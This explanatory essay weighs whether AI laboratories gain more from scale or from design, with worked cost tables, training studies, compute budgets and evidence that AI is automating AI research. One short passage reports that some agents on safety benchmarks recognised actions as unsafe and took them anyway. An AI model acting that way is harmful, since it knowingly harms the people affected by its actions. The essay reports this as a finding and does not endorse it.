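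Ordinary scoring rules encourage models to guess, and rewarding them for abstaining addresses this. The best evidence that it can work is that guessing is easy to change. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, one sentence about penalties in the prompt more than tripled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers. However, that experiment changed the prompt rather than the reward, and we can't tell from the low hallucination rates of some recent models how much of the improvement came from a changed reward.

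Instructions are a much weaker remedy for unsafe actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that safety instructions in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10% in four benchmarks. In several benchmarks, some agents recognized an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

Test-time compute helps with many written tasks, as Kelly and colleagues found when they varied the models' reasoning effort, but it can also make performance worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, so the researchers built their own tasks, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. They counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. By that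 standard, longer reasoning hurt performance on some of the tasks. Because the tasks were built to find the problem, the results don't show how often ordinary users meet it.

The same study also included tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse. Longer reasoning hardly hurt performance on these tasks. Extra size and extra reasoning therefore seem to cause different failures, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

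A change in training can reverse the harm from long reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Before further training, their accuracy collapsed as reasoning grew longer, and after ordinary reinforcement learning it was erratic. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer made accuracy rise with length, to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised it to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

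### Do these remedies work only on large models?

A defender of scaling can reply, with good evidence, that these fixes depend on the underlying model. A redesigned answer format doesn't help if the model's judgment is wrong, and a model has to understand a document before retrieval can help it. Only the largest GPT-3 made much use of written feedback, and in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, a sentence stating that advice had expired helped the large models far more than the small ones.

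A simple formula makes the claim easier to test. Let a be the share of tasks a model is able to do, and u the share of those on which it uses that ability as the user wants. Then

success = a × u

In Zyskind's experiment, a is 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Its ordinary answers stated the right status for 8% of questions, so u is about 8%. The new format raised u to about 97%. The table adds two invented cases.

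| Case | a | u | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary answer | 98% | 8% | 8% |
| Perfect judgment, ordinary answer (invented) | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, new format | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Weak model, new format (invented) | 20% | 97% | 19% |

The defender's point, shown in the last row, is correct, but the second row shows that it doesn't apply to further scaling. Once a is close to 1, improving the model gains almost nothing unless u also rises.

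Evidence from Zyskind suggests that greater scale does not raise u by itself, at least for reporting. Across 22 models that read identical papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately and had larger gaps between judgment and report. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because the gap equals a × (1 − u). With u fixed at 8%, the gap grows from 55 to 90 points as a rises from 60% to 98%, even though the reports get no worse. But if capability had raised u substantially, the gap should have shrunk.

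A remedy that once required a very large model may later work on a small one. In 2022, a model needed about 175 billion parameters to make much use of written feedback. Two years later, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outscored a model five times its size on general ability.

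## How should a laboratory divide its effort between scale and design?

To set its budget, a laboratory has to estimate the marginal return of each option, which is how much the next sum of money could reduce a particular failure. The options include a larger pretraining run, more post-training, better data, longer reasoning, better tests and more researchers. The laboratory can't rely on whether scale or design has helped more in the past, because a remedy that works well on one model may do little for another.

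### What the next $10 million buys

Suppose that an agent which handles refunds makes a mistake in 20% of cases. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | Cost | Failure rate afterwards | Fall per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | $100 million | 15.0% | 0.50 points |
| More post-training | $100 million | 12.0% | 0.80 points |
| Better training data | $40 million | 17.2% | 0.70 points |
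| Longer reasoning for each case | $20 million a year | 18.0% | 1.00 point |
| More researchers | $30 million a year | 18.8% | 0.40 points |

Spending on longer reasoning has the highest return, but the laboratory has to pay for it again every year. Spending on researchers has the lowest, though the one-year figure omits any improvement their work may bring to later models. Returns usually shrink as spending on an option grows, so the laboratory should move money to the option with the highest return until the returns are equal. A different failure, such as ignorance of rare facts, would need its own table, and the order of the options could be reversed.

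Evaluation isn't in the table because a test doesn't fix anything by itself, but it can still be the best purchase. Suppose the laboratory has two methods of post-training, one that removes 40% of the mistakes and one that removes 10%, and it can't tell which is which. If it picks at random, it removes 25% of the mistakes on average, or 5 points. A $5 million test that identifies the better method raises this to 8 points. The gain is 3 points, or 6 per $10 million, which is far more than any option in the table provides.

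### How the answer can flip

Now suppose that the laboratory has $200 million to divide between pretraining and post-training. Each $100 million spent on pretraining removes a quarter of the remaining mistakes, and each $100 million spent on post-training removes 40% of them. If the two effects are independent, the failure rate is

F = 20% × 0.75^m × 0.6^n

where m and n are the amounts spent on pretraining and post-training, in units of $100 million. The last column of the table changes one assumption. Post-training now removes 60% of the mistakes if the laboratory has first made the model larger.

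| Plan | Independent effects | Scale makes post-training more effective |
|---|---|---|
| All to post-training | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Half to each | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| All to pretraining | 11.3% | 11.3% |

If scale and post-training reduce mistakes independently, the laboratory should spend all its money on post-training. It should divide the money between the two if scale makes post-training effective enough to remove more than 52% of the larger model's mistakes.

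A limit on post-training can also change which plan is better. If no amount of post-training could bring the current model's failure rate below 10%, the first plan would leave it at 10%, and dividing the money would be better even if the effects were independent.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

There is some evidence for both the interaction and the limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve,

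R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, R0 the success rate at the start and A the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Some design choices raised the ceiling. In one setup, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, which lowered the error floor from 48% to 39%. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra reinforcement learning at the old precision would have achieved that. Other popular changes mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the researchers had combined their best choices into one recipe, so the value of a design change depends on which other changes are made with it.

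Small experiments can favour the wrong design, as the two invented recipes below show. Both start at 20% with B = 1, but C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours for the quick recipe and 6,000 for the slow one.

| GPU-hours | Quick recipe, ceiling of 50% | Slow recipe, ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| 8,000 | 44.0% | 42.9% |
| 32,000 | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| 128,000 | 49.5% | 58.2% |

Khatri and colleagues saw this reversal in their experiments. For example, letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. They recommend fitting a curve to each option's results and comparing the predicted ceilings instead of early scores. For their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

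The interaction with scale appears when the recipe is applied to a larger model, with 17 billion active parameters. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. That comparison leaves out the computing power used to pretrain the larger model, and the two models also differ in network design, so it is better evidence for the direction of the interaction than for its size.

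The ceilings are less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most budgets. Before that, a law without a ceiling, in which success rises with the logarithm of computing power, fitted the data about as well as a law with one. Both laws gave reliable forecasts for mathematics up to twice the computing power used for the fit, but their forecasts for coding and planning were less dependable. Telling the two laws apart requires data from a very wide range of computing power, as does telling slow failures from failures with a floor.

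A rising curve also doesn't guarantee that the model is improving on other tests. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, the model's scores on the held-back problems kept rising after its scores on other tests had stopped rising.

Laboratories have increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning very quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Laboratories can sustain such increases only while the starting amount is small. From 3.75% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase leads to 37.5%, and a second leads to nearly four times the compute used for pretraining.

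### Where the computing budget goes

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes a small part of the company's computing budget for research and development. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI with newer estimates for two Chinese companies, whose spending became public when they listed their shares.

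| Company | Period of spending | Computing budget for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was only one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. The share for final runs would be 12% if the cost were spread over one year and 8% if it were spread over three.

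The cost of the runs is harder to estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The three low values give $130 million, and the three high values give nearly $1.2 billion. Even that unlikely maximum is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

MiniMax's higher share comes largely from a video model, which accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost. Excluding its video models lowers the share to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research on them. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the calculations performed than of the spending.

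These shares describe average spending, so they can't show whether one more dollar would do more good in an experiment or in a final training run. A laboratory's total spending can rise while the scale of its released models falls. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it projected that OpenAI's computing budget for research and development would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

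### Training on a text or looking it up

A laboratory can also choose between training a model on a text and storing the text for the model to search. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. They then gave each model five passages per question from stores of different sizes.

In the median case, a fairly small store of one token per parameter, or about a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model, brought 91% of the largest gain observed. Once a model had trained on more than about five tokens per parameter, each stored token replaced several tokens of further pretraining. For the larger models, a store built from text they had already trained on kept 72% to 92% of the gain.

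Which models benefited most from retrieval depended on how the researchers measured success. Retrieval raised the probability given to the right answer, which is close to what training loss measures, more in small models. On multiple-choice questions, it raised accuracy more in larger and more thoroughly trained models. A laboratory that judged retrieval by probability might therefore add it to the models whose accuracy would improve least.

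The study compares numbers of tokens, not the computing power needed to process them. Pretraining uses about 6 operations per parameter for each token, but only once, while reading a token in a prompt uses about 2 every time. If retrieval adds 1,000 tokens to each question, after 3 billion questions it has used as much computing power as pretraining the same model on another trillion tokens. Stored text is much easier to correct than a model's parameters. The models in the study are small and used a single, simple retrieval system, so the exact trade-off between retrieval and pretraining may not apply to a leading model.

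### The argument over scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on computing power in the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped in the short run, but general methods based on search and learning eventually did much better because they could use the growing supply of cheap computation. Design still matters in Sutton's argument, which favours designs that keep improving as computing power grows. This is also why Khatri and colleagues judge a training recipe by its ceiling.

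Sara Hooker, who formerly led Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that training compute has become a poor guide to performance. Newer small models often beat much larger older ones, and gains increasingly come from better data, post-training and computation when the model is used. Hooker also considers large networks inefficient at learning rare patterns, since much of their capacity goes to a small number of unusual cases. The comparisons between newer and older models are good evidence that design matters, but they don't show that scale has stopped working, since the newer models often had more training text and the same improvements might help a large model too.

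Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, took a similar view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He expected a return to research, this time with very large computers, partly because the supply of text for pretraining is finite and partly because models generalize much worse than people do. His example was a coding model that fixes one bug, introduces a second, and then brings back the first when it fixes the second. A possible cause is that companies design reinforcement learning around the tests they want to do well on.

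The falling losses that OpenAI published a year later don't refute Sutskever, because they reflect better data and methods as well as scale. Sutton's argument is about decades, but a laboratory budgets for a year or two, so a design that more computing power will eventually make obsolete can still be worth funding if it prevents failures in the meantime.

Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon on its internal index of ability to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). This explanation does not separate the effects of the two causes, and organisational investment could include better research as well as more staff. It also concerns general ability rather than reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call for work aimed directly at reliability, because the agents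 they tested had improved much less in reliability than in accuracy.

### Design needs computing power, and AI does some of it

A laboratory cannot fully separate compute from design, because researchers need computing power to find out which designs work. Khatri and colleagues' study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times as much as its largest single run. A laboratory that hires more researchers but gives them too few chips for their experiments may get little for its money. As a partial counterexample, Sutskever notes that the experiments behind the transformer needed no more than 64 chips. Small experiments can produce a good idea, but it may take much larger runs to show that the idea still helps at scale.

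AI models now do part of the design work themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. It gave 20 models eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data. Each model could only describe experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the researchers compared each model with the best expert attempt.

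The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 GPU-hours to reach a result and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, regardless of the compute used, doubled every 14.6 months and didn't accelerate. Models' efficiency at matching an expert therefore improved faster than their ability to surpass one.

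The tasks had a given goal, a clear score and quick feedback, but much research has none of these. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments worth thousands of dollars. Choosing what to work on is also hard to test, because experts disagree. When Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, it estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

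A large gain in one part of research can have a modest effect on the whole. If experiments take up half of a project's time and better choices make them 2.3 times as fast, the project becomes only 1.4 times as fast.

The laboratories' own experience is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some components. In an interview published several weeks later, in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company's situation or its judgment may have changed between the two.

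METR reached a stronger conclusion about Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

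If AI makes each experiment more productive, the marginal return on computing power used for experiments rises. A laboratory then has a reason to give experiments a larger share of its chips, even if it expects its biggest gains to come from scale.

### A draft and an unattended agent

The right split also depends on what people will use the model for. Suppose a laboratory could pay for a larger model that would get 900 of 1,000 tasks right and 100 wrong. For the same money, it could train its current model to decline tasks when it is unsure. That model would get 800 right and 20 wrong, and leave 180 to a person.

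Correcting a mistake or doing a task that the model declined takes $10 worth of a person's time. A mistake that nobody catches costs $500. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 tasks, again with invented numbers.

| Use | Larger model | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, and a person catches every mistake | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Draft, and a person misses one mistake in ten | $5,900 | $2,980 |
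| Unattended agent | $50,000 | $11,800 |

For drafts, the larger model is the better investment if the checker catches every mistake, because correcting a wrong draft costs no more than writing one from scratch. If the checker misses one mistake in ten, the cautious model is better, so a laboratory that relies on human review needs to know how often reviewers miss mistakes. For an unattended agent, the cautious model is better whenever a mistake costs more than $22.50.

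The same reasoning applies to test-time compute. Suppose that longer reasoning costs an extra $1 per task, or $1,000 for 1,000 tasks, and cuts the cautious model's mistakes on those tasks from 20 to 10. Avoiding those 10 mistakes saves $5,000 when the agent works alone, but only $100 when a person would have caught every mistake.
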